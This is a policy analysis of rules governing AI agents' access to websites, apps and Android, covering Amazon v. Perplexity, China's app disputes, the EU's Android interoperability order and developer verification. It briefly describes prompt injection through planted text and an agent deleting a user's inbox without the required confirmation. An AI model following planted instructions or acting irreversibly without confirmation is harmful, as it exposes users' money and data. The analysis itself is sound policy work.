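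Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Amazon alleged that Comet broke the site's terms of service, made shopping there worse and created privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. It also accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

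On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the users' permission could not make up for this. Perplexity appealed. In filings listed in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law. The appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

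On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. It held that the user gains access to Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity itself probably does not. If Perplexity did not gain access, it no longer mattered whether Amazon had authorised it to. EFF, a digital rights group, had urged the court to adopt this reading. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

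On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full Ninth Circuit. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the injunction. The underlying suit went back to the district court and is still undecided.

The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and disclaimed any broader principle about agentic AI, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. Comet runs on the user's own computer. A court might rule differently on an agent that opened Amazon from a browser on its developer's servers, because it would be harder to say that the user was the one gaining access. Gemini's screen automation looks closer to Comet in this respect because it runs the target app on the user's phone.

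The court also did not order Amazon to let agents in. Meta launched a shopping agent called Muse in September, and Amazon blocked it 13 days later. 刘 reports that shoppers saw a notice saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the terms of use they had agreed to. The notice relies on Amazon's contract with its customer, which the CFAA ruling did not address. A website in the United States can therefore still use technical means to block an agent, even if it cannot show that the agent's developer violated the CFAA.

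### Whether the user's consent is enough

Those who think the user's consent should be enough see an agent as a tool. In 冀's example, a user tells an agent to book a window seat from Beijing to Hangzhou. The user could lawfully press every button in the airline's app by hand, so it seems odd for the same press to become unlawful when the user delegates it. The argument is strongest for people who struggle to use apps themselves, such as an elderly patient trying to book a hospital appointment. If the agent's developer also needed permission from thousands of apps, some of them competitors, those competitors could keep the agent out of the market.

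The tool argument depends on the agent doing what the user asked. Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University whom 闫 quotes, says the user bears the consequences so long as the agent carries out the instructions accurately. An agent fails this condition if it obeys an instruction planted in a product description or misreads the checkout page. The airline or bank receives the same taps whether or not the agent followed the user's instructions, and may have to deal with the refund if it didn't.

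Users also cannot consent for everybody whose data an agent sees. A WeChat chat contains messages from friends who never agreed to have them sent to ByteDance in screenshots. 冀 concedes that agents could gather too much data in the user's name, and that large-scale automation could disrupt apps' security systems.

Frost & Sullivan's consultancy paper *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026) argues against what it calls invasive agents, which bypass an app's official interfaces. These agents can read sensitive information without authorisation and leave it unclear who is liable when money disappears. If an agent needed consent from both the user and the app's owner, the owner could settle such matters in advance. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, has agreed to let Meta's Muse complete purchases at eligible shops.

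But a general veto lets an app refuse an agent without giving a reason, and companies can use it against rivals. A chatbot app such as DeepSeek has no obvious security reason to refuse every operation by Doubao. Alipay has refused Doubao, yet according to 张 its own agent uses screen automation in merchants' mini-programs (small apps inside Alipay) if the merchants have not built an interface for it. Users who switch to Alipay's AI version authorise this for all mini-programs by default. WeChat is more consistent, since its agent asks for the developer's permission first and then the user's.

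ByteDance's apps were open to Doubao from the first day, and an assistant that chooses where to shop could favour ByteDance's own shop inside its video app, Douyin. Sacks describes a proposal to treat such agents as gatekeepers and forbid them from steering users this way.

A narrower veto would let an app refuse an agent only on stated security grounds. Legal experts at a Fudan University symposium broadly favoured this, according to *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外* (宁, 2026). They would let the user's consent suffice for everyday tasks and accept an extra safeguard for payments and other sensitive business. One lawyer, Chi Cheng, suggested that agents handle ticket bookings and searches, while the user performs or separately confirms any disposal of assets. Gemini already works roughly this way when it hands the checkout to the user.

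The difficulty is that any company can plead security. Two participants at Fudan said that commercial interest is the real reason for most blocks and that security is often the public excuse. Another warned that people disagree widely on what counts as a major property interest. Two tests would help:

- **Does the company let its own agent do the same thing?** If so, it should have to explain why a rival's agent is more dangerous.
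- **Would a smaller restriction remove the danger?** A bank could use SAEP to block transfers but let an agent look up branch opening hours.

A bank that blocks transfers by every agent passes both tests. DeepSeek's complete refusal would probably fail the second, and Alipay would have to explain how it meets the first. WeChat is a mixed case because it handles private messages and payments but also ordinary bookings. Lost advertising revenue would not count as a security ground. In Singapore Management University's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham suggests addressing that loss with paid interfaces and revenue sharing.

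The limited veto has the best case of the three because it covers losses that the user's consent cannot settle and gives incumbents less room to exclude rivals. However, somebody must judge the stated grounds for refusal. The European Commission has done so in one case, under competition law. Meta barred general AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface and later admitted them for a fee. The Commission found that the fee had the same effect as a ban and in June 2026 ordered Meta to restore access on the old terms, as 冀 recounts. That order depended on Meta's market power, though, and a small app that turned away agents would be unlikely to attract the Commission's attention.

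### Whether an agent must identify itself

An app can apply any of these rules only if it knows an agent is present. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). A user-agent string is a short text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity's reluctance is understandable, because Amazon had already said it would not admit the agent. As long as a site may refuse agents for any reason, disguised agents can get in where honest ones are blocked.

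Identification still has clear benefits. A bank that knows an agent is acting can ask for a fingerprint before a transfer instead of freezing the account. If an order is disputed, the shop's records would show whether a person or a program placed it. The duty to identify would work best if apps had only a limited right to refuse agents, because that would remove much of the reason for agents to hide.

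An agent could also disclose that it is an agent without naming its developer. In Chrome, for example, when an agent uses a form that a website has offered as a tool, the browser marks the submission as coming from an agent and identifies the tool to the page, according to Google's *Declarative API*. A shop could then add a check for all agents, but would find it harder to single out a rival's agent. Android 17 will similarly hide from an app which assistant is calling it through AppFunctions. The drawback is that a bank may have good reason to trust one agent and not another.

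A malicious agent can still misidentify itself, because a user-agent string is only text and any program can send Chrome's. A cryptographic signature would be much harder to fake, and on a phone the operating system could confirm the agent's identity, since it already tracks which assistant opened the session. An app would still need fraud checks for programs that pose as human users.

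## Europe's order to open Android to rival assistants

Europe's main dispute is over a platform owner's power to keep rival agents off the whole phone, whereas in the Chinese and American disputes, companies tried to keep agents out of their own apps and websites. Google lets only preloaded assistants automate the screen or use other apps' typed actions, so a user who downloads a rival to Gemini cannot have it reorder groceries in the shop's app. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to open these and other Android features to rivals by August 2027.

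### Equal access and its one exception

The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other companies need to reach customers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a gatekeeper, and Android is one of the services the law covers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other providers free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own services use. So if Gemini can operate a taxi app, a rival assistant must be able to as well.

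The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the integrity of the operating system or the device's features, provided it justifies them. The Commission has read the exception narrowly. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's competition-law blog, describes the March 2025 decision on opening the iPhone to other companies' connected devices. In that decision, the Commission found that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but included only integrity. It also ruled that a gatekeeper cannot refuse other companies access on the grounds that it does not trust them, since nobody else can verify that judgment.

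This distinction is a problem for agents because one of the most likely harms doesn't damage Android itself. If a planted instruction makes an assistant email a bank statement to a stranger, every permission has worked as designed. On a strict reading, Google could hardly use the exception to prevent such a leak.

The Commission issued its order through a specification procedure, which sets out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It opened the case in January 2026, with six months to decide, and published draft measures on 27 April. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the final measures are legally binding, but they carry no fine and are not a finding that Google broke the law. If Google ignored them, the Commission could open separate proceedings and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

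### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A about the decision, lists 11 features that Google must open. Google may set eligibility conditions for five of them.

| Feature | What a rival assistant gains | Conditions allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | The user can open it over whatever is on the screen | No |
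| Always-on hotword detection | The user can call it by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised access to app data | It can search data that apps have stored on the phone for assistants | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | It can use the screen, location and other signals to offer help unasked | Yes |
| Ambient data | It receives live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
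| Structured on-device integration | It can call other apps' typed actions | Yes |
| Screen automation | It can operate other apps on a virtual display | Yes |
| System integration | It can change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | It can use the models built into Android, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| On-device model implementation | It can run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
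| Background execution | It can keep working while the user does something else | No |

Structured on-device integration includes Google apps such as Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps and Messages. Centralised access to app data concerns AppSearch, an index on the phone. Scott Morton (2026) points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that only the default assistant can use AppSearch, and only one app can be the default. Under the order, several assistants must be able to search the data at once. Context-aware intelligence would let a rival assistant do what Google's Magic Cue does now, such as showing a flight number from the user's email when their partner asks for it in a message.

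Apps still decide which typed actions and stored data they share with assistants. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, so the order doesn't settle whether a bank or shop may refuse a rival's agent.

Google must provide all 11 features free of charge, including on other manufacturers' Android phones. It may not require an assistant to be the default, or make users take extra steps that Gemini doesn't require. When Gemini gains a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time.

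The division between the two groups is odd in places. Google can require an assistant to qualify before letting it dim the display, but not before giving it a live feed from the microphone, camera and screen. An assistant that failed to qualify for context-aware intelligence might still see much of the same screen through ambient data. Users have to consent to ambient access, as they do for Google's services. Ordinary apps can already ask for the microphone and camera, but continuous access is more sensitive, and the Commission doesn't explain in its questions and answers why assistants don't have to qualify for it.

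### Certification from application to appeal

For the five restricted features, an assistant has to obtain certification, a finding that it meets the set conditions. The decision calls an assistant that passes a "Qualified AI assistant". Taking the Commission's timetable together with the account in Wolters Kluwer, the process should work like this:

1. Google writes the terms. It has to publish a draft by 1 February 2027, so that developers and the Commission can comment, and the final version by 1 May. The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. They may cover privacy, security and integrity, but Google may not add commercial requirements.
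2. From 1 May, developers can apply to Google or to a trusted certification authority, an outside body that Google has approved for the purpose. Services that are not AI services apply through a separate process.
3. The certifier checks what the assistant can do, how well it withstands the risks of acting as an agent, and how its developer handles security. It has four weeks from receiving the application to decide.
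4. Google releases the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The user still has to consent before a certified assistant can use them.
5. If Google later has a "consistent body of evidence" that a certified assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users, it can suspend the assistant's access temporarily.
6. Google can also revoke a certificate. The developer can appeal to a body that Google appoints.

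A developer who applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before the features are due. The Commission allows Google another year, until August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Four weeks is enough for thousands of automated test runs. As with app review, the harder problem is handling the developer's later changes to the model. If every new model needs another four-week assessment, Gemini could improve every few days while its rivals wait. Google will have to address this in its draft terms, which it does not appear to have published early.

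### What changed after April

Most of this certification system is new. The April draft opened the features to all apps, and the table shows the main changes.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11, by the Commission's count |
| Checks on developers | Only by neutral third parties, and equally for Google | By Google or an authority it approves, for five features |
| Disputes | An independent mechanism | A body that Google appoints |
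| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 for most features | 1 August 2027 |
| Google's progress reports | Five kinds, with public versions of each | One kind with a public version by default, the rest if the Commission asks |
| Technical means | Often a named type of interface | More often a result to achieve |

The Commission lost less than the first row implies. The draft listed proactive suggestions and links with Google's services as separate features, and both now seem to fall under other features. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 remaining features, apparently because it still treats the links with Google's services as a separate feature.

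The requirements in the last two rows determine how easily outsiders can tell whether Google is complying. The Commission's April draft would have required Google to create or open an API, a documented interface that other programs can call, through which a rival could register its wake word. In July, the Commission required only "the ability to enrol a sound model". A rival can check whether an API works as documented and complain if it doesn't. To enforce the July requirement, which specifies only a result, the Commission has to test whether the rival's wake word works as well as "Hey Google". Even the April draft lacked measurable performance standards for this feature, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, whereas in the Apple case the Commission had set explicit figures for the delay and capacity of a Wi-Fi feature.

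The looser wording has some advantages. Assistants change quickly, and an order tied to one interface could soon guarantee access that nobody wants. Under such an order, Google could also publish an API that works badly and claim to have complied. But the looser wording makes the Commission's own job harder and gives rivals fewer reports they could use to help it.

### Apple's objections

Apple (2026) objected to the April draft in a 38-page response on 13 May. The measures don't bind Apple, but Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone's operating system, so Apple had reason to fear a similar order. Its response also covers battery life, intellectual property and the limits of the law.

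Apple wrote that asking the user for consent "merely shifts the blame to the user who clicked 'Allow.'" It cited a survey in which 205 people decided what data an AI agent could use. Nobody made appropriate choices for every type of data, and 90 per cent granted too much access. When the agent wrongly declared that it needed some data, 78 per cent allowed it. The draft also discouraged recurring prompts and let developers word their own consent requests inside their apps, so a dishonest developer could make a risky request sound harmless. Apple's objection is well founded, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. It applies equally to Gemini, whose users also have to understand a permission screen.

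Apple's second objection was to the limits on vetting. Under the draft, a simple game could have asked to control other apps, and Google would have had to justify a refusal. Checks could apply only to apps from Google Play, although the features had to be open to apps from any source. Apple considered independent vetting unworkable because it would be unclear who was responsible if a certified app caused harm. Apple wrote that taking the decision away from the platform owner "removes the referee from the pitch". However, Apple and Google each have an assistant that competes with the apps they would be judging.

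Apple's third objection concerned injected instructions. Apple said a single compromised app that could operate the others would become "a launch pad" for actions across the phone. It also cited a case with no attacker, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta director's inbox in February 2026 after losing track of her instruction to wait for confirmation.

This argument also applies to Gemini, since planted instructions can mislead it too. The risk is a good reason to restrict every assistant, but to justify access for Gemini alone, Google would have to show that Gemini resists such attacks better than its rivals or that Google can better contain the damage. Apple instead argues from incentives, saying that platform owners are responsible for the whole device while app developers are not. That is partly true, but the Commission rejected a similar appeal to trust in Apple's own case.

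### A system agent between the rival and the phone

Apple proposed an alternative in which rivals never operate other apps themselves. A trusted agent inside the operating system would carry out their requests. Suppose the user asks a rival assistant to reorder last week's groceries:

1. The assistant works out what the user wants and sends the system agent a request in ordinary language.
2. The system agent decides which apps and data the request needs. It could search past orders in the grocery app but keep the user's messages and banking apps out of reach.
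3. It checks the proposed action and, where appropriate, asks the user to confirm it.
4. It fills the cart and returns only the result to the assistant.

The design has advantages for security and for small developers. If the rival's model followed a planted instruction to fetch a bank statement, a separate program could block the request. The kernel in Aura, the research design for a phone operating system, works in much the same way. Small developers would have less to build, because the system agent would turn their requests into reliable actions.

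But Apple offered no test results, and a system agent that reads screens can also be manipulated by text on them. The commercial problem is more serious, because a rival could do only what the platform owner's agent could and would do. If the system agent could not find a vegetarian substitute for a sold-out lasagne, a more capable rival assistant would not help. The platform owner might also learn what its competitors' users ask for.

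Apple promised that users could call up rival assistants and see them on screen in equivalent ways, but it did not promise those assistants equivalent power to act. The proposal would fit Article 6(7) much better if Siri and Gemini had to send their requests through the same system agent, under the same limits. Apple did not offer this, and elsewhere in its response it called equal vetting for the platform owner "a false equivalence".

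### The case for equal access

About 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. The European Commission argues that Gemini is uniquely placed to become the leading assistant on these devices, because Google can distribute it widely and give it deep access to the system. A rival with a better model still cannot match Gemini if that model cannot open other apps, such as a taxi app.

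Scott Morton adds that most people carry only one phone, so a company that controls the phone controls access to its user. She fears a repeat of what happened in search, where Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year for default placement and rivals never got the queries they needed to improve. American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo the result, largely without success. If assistants learn from use in the same way, opening Android after Gemini has become dominant would be too late.

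This is a forecast, and Scott Morton acknowledges that AI companies arguably face stronger competition today than search companies did in the early years of search. She is a senior fellow at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank funded by European governments and companies. She wrote before the final decision, and the draft she praised included much less certification.

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) gives Google's main counterexample, which is that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, though these apps run in ordinary sandboxes. Kleidermacher and Liderman run Android security at Google. Their figure is good evidence that rivals can attract users as chatbots, but much weaker evidence that they can compete with Gemini as agents, since Android keeps them from operating other apps.

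### Who controls the certificate

Certification addresses many of Apple's complaints about vetting, but it gives Google a say over its competitors. The five restricted features cover much of what makes an agent useful, namely knowing what the user is doing and acting on it. Wolters Kluwer finds Google's role in certification hard to reconcile with the Apple decision, in which the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7).

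The most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents more dangerous than headphones. That would be reasonable, because an assistant that misreads a checkout page can spend the user's money, while headphones that connect badly are only an annoyance. But that risk makes clear conditions more important, and the ones quoted in the commentary are vague. The right-hand column below illustrates how Google could make each of them testable.

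| Condition in the decision | Difficulty | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| "advanced reasoning capabilities" to act on the user's intent | No threshold, and ability is not safety | Completes a set share of published tasks |
| "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" | Does not fix which attacks, or how many may succeed | Resists a set share of attacks, with Gemini's score published too |
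| "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" | Judges the developer's habits, not the product | Fixes reported flaws within a set number of days |

The first condition would keep out the simple game that worried Apple. It could also exclude a modest assistant that does three things reliably, perhaps for elderly users, while admitting a powerful model that is better at getting around its limits.

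Suspension has a similar weakness because Google decides what counts as a consistent body of evidence, and a wrongly suspended assistant could lose its users before an appeal succeeded. But Google needs to act fast if an assistant starts emptying bank accounts. A short suspension that expired unless an independent body confirmed it would let Google do so while limiting the harm from wrongful suspensions.

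Google has the opposite objection. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that outside authorities could certify assistants without oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer, and they want Google to have the final word on approval, suspension and revocation. If *Keeping the Gate* is right, Google already controls suspension and revocation and also chooses the authorities. It lacks a veto over each application, which is the power a competitor could most easily abuse.

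They also say the decision requires a way for users to bypass certification and grant screen automation to any app. The Commission's questions and answers don't mention a bypass. If there is one, certification is only a default, and a scammer could talk a victim through turning it off over the telephone. A bypass would also protect hobbyists and small developers who are wrongly refused certification, so details matter, such as whether the phone imposes a waiting period before the bypass takes effect.

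Twelve outside experts signed Google's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB. Their warnings may well be right, but these companies could earn money from a demanding certification scheme.

### Tiered access and the Cyber Resilience Act

A less blunt approach would match the conditions to the risk. Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle, one of the signatories, proposes judging risk by the level of access, the data involved and the type of action. The July decision has only two levels, open and restricted, and puts dimming the display at the same level as placing orders in other apps.

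The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), an EU law on the security of products that contain software, offers a model. It sorts products by risk and requires stricter checks for some of them, including operating systems. Applied to assistants, the same idea might produce three tiers:

| What the assistant may do | Example | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change harmless settings | Dim the display | The developer's declaration and the user's consent |
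| Read private data or make changes the user can undo | Find a flight number, fill a cart | Published security tests, repeated for each new model |
| Take irreversible actions | Pay, send a message | Independent assessment and a confirmation shown by the operating system |

A small developer could start in the lowest tier and move up. Android could easily enforce the tiers for typed actions, but not for screen automation, because it cannot identify a tap's purpose. Screen automation would therefore have to go in the top tier, or Android would have to make every assistant leave the last step to the user, as Gemini does with purchases.

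Apple and DEKRA go further and argue that the CRA conflicts with opening Android at all, because it requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker can reach a product. But it does not require them to eliminate every one, and Google already accepted this kind of exposure when it built screen automation for Gemini. The Commission says the CRA continues to apply alongside its order.

Tying access to the CRA has two drawbacks. The law covers product security, so an assistant could meet all its requirements and still order the wrong groceries. As adopted, its main obligations apply only from December 2027, four months after Google's deadline, so the first certificates could not depend on them.

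### Google's appeal and Apple's Siri

Google confirmed on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed to the EU's General Court against the decision and a second one on sharing search data. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google argues that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported that Google also says Android is already open to other services. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the 2027 deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

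Google might also comply by removing features from Gemini. Article 6(7) guarantees rivals only what Google's own services get, so if Gemini lost screen automation, rivals would have no claim to it either. *European Commission* (2026), a commentary on the technology blog Daring Fireball, lists as one possible outcome that Google reduces Gemini in the EU to the privileges of an ordinary app. It also predicts that new system-level AI features on Android will reach Europe late or never, since Google would have to make each one work for rivals before releasing it there.

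Apple has withheld its new Siri from the EU. A Siri that acts inside other companies' apps on European iPhones would strengthen rivals' claim to the same access. Apple told the Commission in May that it was "not prepared to make those trade-offs for iOS". Scott Morton, writing in July, doubted that Apple would want to stay out of a market of 500 million people for long. She also wants the Commission to be ready to investigate the AI partnership that Apple and Google announced in January 2026. If Apple launched the new Siri in Europe with Google's technology and rivals still had no comparable access, Google would also have a privileged position on iPhones, which the Android order does not cover.

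## What the controls cost developers and what openness costs users

The rules also disadvantage users, who had no say in them. Europeans cannot use the new Siri because Apple would rather withhold it than open the iPhone to rival assistants on the same terms. Android users cannot yet choose a rival to Gemini that can order a taxi in another app.

| | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs of control** | | |
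| Delay | Developers awaiting a decision, users awaiting an update | Apple's months-long block on updates to AI coding apps |
| Compliance work | Every developer, with the most per user falling on small ones | Registration, declarations and security tests |
| Products never built | Would-be developers, and users who never learn what they missed | An independent phone agent |
| Dependence on a competitor's judgement | Rival assistants and their users | Google's role in certifying Gemini's rivals |
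| Lost tools | Power users, and disabled people who rely on general-purpose apps | Automation apps that lose accessibility access |
| **Costs of openness** | | |
| Fraud | Victims, and banks that refund them | A fake security app that steals login codes |
| Data loss | Users and the people they share data with | The OpenClaw agent that deleted an inbox |
| Defensive work | Every target app, even if few of its customers use agents | A bank that has to tell an agent's taps from a thief's |

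A wrongly approved agent is easier to notice than a wrongly refused one. If a store admits an agent that empties bank accounts, the victims complain and journalists name the store, but patients never hear of a rejected agent that would have helped thousands of them book hospital appointments. Platform owners therefore have a reason to refuse too much, apart from any wish to protect their own assistants. Agent developers have a reason to be careless, because other people pay for much of the damage. For example, a bank has to improve its fraud checks whether or not it wanted agents in its app.

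Compliance costs also favour large companies. A $50,000 security assessment would cost a tenth of a cent per user for an assistant with 50 million users, but $5 per user for one with 10,000.

In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), Bostoen and Krämer consider dependence on a competitor the more immediate danger. A company that controls a phone's operating system can preinstall its own agent, make it the default and give rivals poorer access. The more distant danger is that a successful agent becomes a gatekeeper itself and steers users towards its owner's other services. Opening phones to rivals would reduce the first danger without removing the second. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from Meta, Qualcomm and several regulators. Meta now has its own shopping agent, so it would gain from easier access to phones.

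### Identity checks for Android developers

Google's broadest action against fraud is Android developer verification, which it announced in August 2025. Developers could long publish Android apps outside Google Play without telling Google who they were. Under the new rules, they must prove their identity and register their apps. Otherwise, the apps will not install in the normal way on certified Android devices, which are those Google has approved to carry its services.

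*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a scam common in Southeast Asia. A caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger and talks them through sideloading a "verification app", which means installing it from outside an app store. The app reads the phone's notifications, so when the victim logs in to the real bank, it captures the login code and the scammer can empty the account. If Google blocks the app, the scammer can publish another at once. Forsythe, who runs product management for Android app safety at Google, expects developer registration to make this slower and more expensive, because the scammer would need a real identity to distribute the malware.

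In March 2026, Forsythe reported that Google had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. This supports the claim that sideloading is riskier, but it does not separate the effect of identity checks from that of Google's review and scanning of apps in its store. Google also has a commercial interest in making its store look safer than the alternatives.

The rules took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They began with apps from participating stores, so they probably do little yet to stop an app that a scammer sends as a link. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. It will expand to every source over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification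 will reach every install source*).

People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes its steps:

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, which prevents anyone from switching off the protection with a single tap.
2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The user restarts the phone and unlocks it again. This ends any phone call or remote session through which a scammer is watching.
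4. The user waits one day, then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The user allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each installation still brings up a warning, which the user can dismiss.

The one-day wait should work better than another warning, because the scam depends on keeping the victim frightened and on the line. The wait gives the victim time to phone the bank or a relative. A patient scammer could still call back the next day, and Forsythe's account of the design includes no test with real or simulated victims.

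Technically minded users can also install unregistered apps with Android Debug Bridge, a tool that usually runs on a connected computer, according to Google's *Android developer verification*.

### Objections from open-source developers

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, objected early. In a statement that OSnews quotes, it said the requirement would "end the F-Droid project" as it exists today. Part of the problem is technical. Most stores distribute the file a developer supplies, but F-Droid builds most of its apps from the published source code and signs them itself, as Winaero explains. This lets users check that an app matches its source. It also means the developer often does not hold the key that signed F-Droid's copy, so it is unclear who should register the app.

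The campaign site Keep Android Open objects to the fee, the contract with Google, the government ID and the evidence of a private signing key. Someone who writes a privacy tool under an authoritarian government may have good reason to stay anonymous, while a criminal can register with someone else's papers. The site also points out that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android. Google could therefore lengthen the wait or remove the option. The advanced flow is a way to opt out, so the campaign's claim that there is "no opt-out" is overstated, but users have no guarantee that Google will keep it.

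Other critics fear that Google will use registration against competitors. EFF says the requirement could give Google "a new lever for maintaining its app store monopoly". More than 40 organisations, including Proton and the Tor Project, signed an open letter in February 2026. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* quotes their complaint that Google is extending its power into channels where it has "no legitimate operational role". CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reports that they asked Google to withdraw the requirement for apps distributed outside its store.

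NewPipe, an open-source app for watching YouTube without advertisements, illustrates the conflict of interest because Google owns YouTube. Mehta (2026) reports in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown* that NewPipe's developers have refused to register and are telling users how to get past the restrictions. To register, they would have to give their names to Google, whose advertising income their app reduces, though there is no sign that Google would have turned NewPipe down.

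Google has kept the requirement but changed how it works. In November 2025 it promised the advanced flow and an account for students and hobbyists. The account requires no fee or government ID, and Google has raised its limit from 20 devices to 50. Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source collections. Android Authority (2025) reported that F-Droid had called Google's assurances that sideloading would survive "clear, concise, and false". The later changes address part of that complaint, because users can turn the restriction off once and leave it off.

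Pogorelec reports that registered apps now make up over 99 per cent of Android installs. Because this figure counts installs, a few very popular apps account for much of it, and many small apps with few users could still be unregistered. Google Play registers 99 per cent of its apps automatically, according to Google's *Android developer verification*, so most of the paperwork falls to developers who chose to stay outside Google's store.

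Registration would identify an agent's developer but would not test the agent, so an honest developer could still register an agent that deletes the wrong photos. Google Play's ban on agents using the accessibility interface does not apply outside the store, so it seems that independent agents distributed elsewhere could still use the interface under registration. Google would, however, know who their developers were and could block their apps more easily.

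### How automation apps fared under earlier limits

A similar dispute arose over automation apps years before agents arrived. Tasker, one of the best known, lets Android users write rules such as "when I plug in headphones, open the music app". Some automations need the accessibility interface because Android offers no other way to press a button in another company's app. Malicious apps have used the same interface to record what people type and to trick them with fake windows.

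Google tried to restrict apps' use of Android's accessibility interface in 2017 but retreated after developers with legitimate uses protested. It tried again in 2021, when, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*, it could recommend alternatives for many of the features that had depended on the interface. The new rules took effect on 15 October that year and let automation tools keep using the interface if their developers declared the use to Google and users consented.

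The limits have tightened since then. Under Google Play's 2026 policy, Tasker's developer could not let a model plan the actions the app takes through the interface, and Advanced Protection blocks even automation that follows fixed rules. Some people who lose tools this way have disabilities. A person with a hand tremor may use an ordinary automation app to replace ten taps with one, but the app does not qualify as an accessibility tool.

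In 2021, Google offered substitutes before it restricted broad access, which reduced the harm to honest developers. With agents, it imposed the restriction first, barring them from the accessibility interface in January 2026 while Android still reserves screen automation and access to other apps' typed actions for approved assistants. Europe's order would close the gap there in August 2027, about 18 months after the ban. Google could have kept a supervised exception for independent agents until then.

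### What access did for handheld computers

The best historical evidence on opening a platform comes from the handheld computers that preceded smartphones. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) examines 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004 and distinguishes two kinds of openness that are often lumped together. A platform owner can grant access, for example by letting other companies build devices that run its operating system. It can also give up control, so that others help decide how the operating system develops.

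Giving independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the platform owner gave. Also giving up control added a gain about a tenth as large. For agents, Google would be granting access if it let a rival assistant use Android's virtual display, and giving up some control if it let an outside body decide which apps the display could open. If the same pattern held for agents, Google could keep its security limits and users would still get most of the new products.

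Boudreau's result may well not apply to AI agents. A badly designed handheld from the 1990s might lose a user's appointments, but it could not place orders across dozens of other companies' services, as an agent can. Boudreau measured the rate of new devices, which is weak evidence about their quality and no evidence about fraud. Platform owners also chose when to open up, so those that did may have had better prospects anyway. With only 21 systems, this is hard to rule out.

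*Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?* finds that innovations spanning the whole system benefited from tight, integrated control in the same industry, which complicates the case for opening everything. Agents need some innovations of this kind, such as a confirmation screen that no app can fake. A better shopping assistant that runs on top of the system is more like an independent device. *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* finds that most of the successful platform owners in early mobile computing opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the system as a whole.

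### What a new burden did to apps

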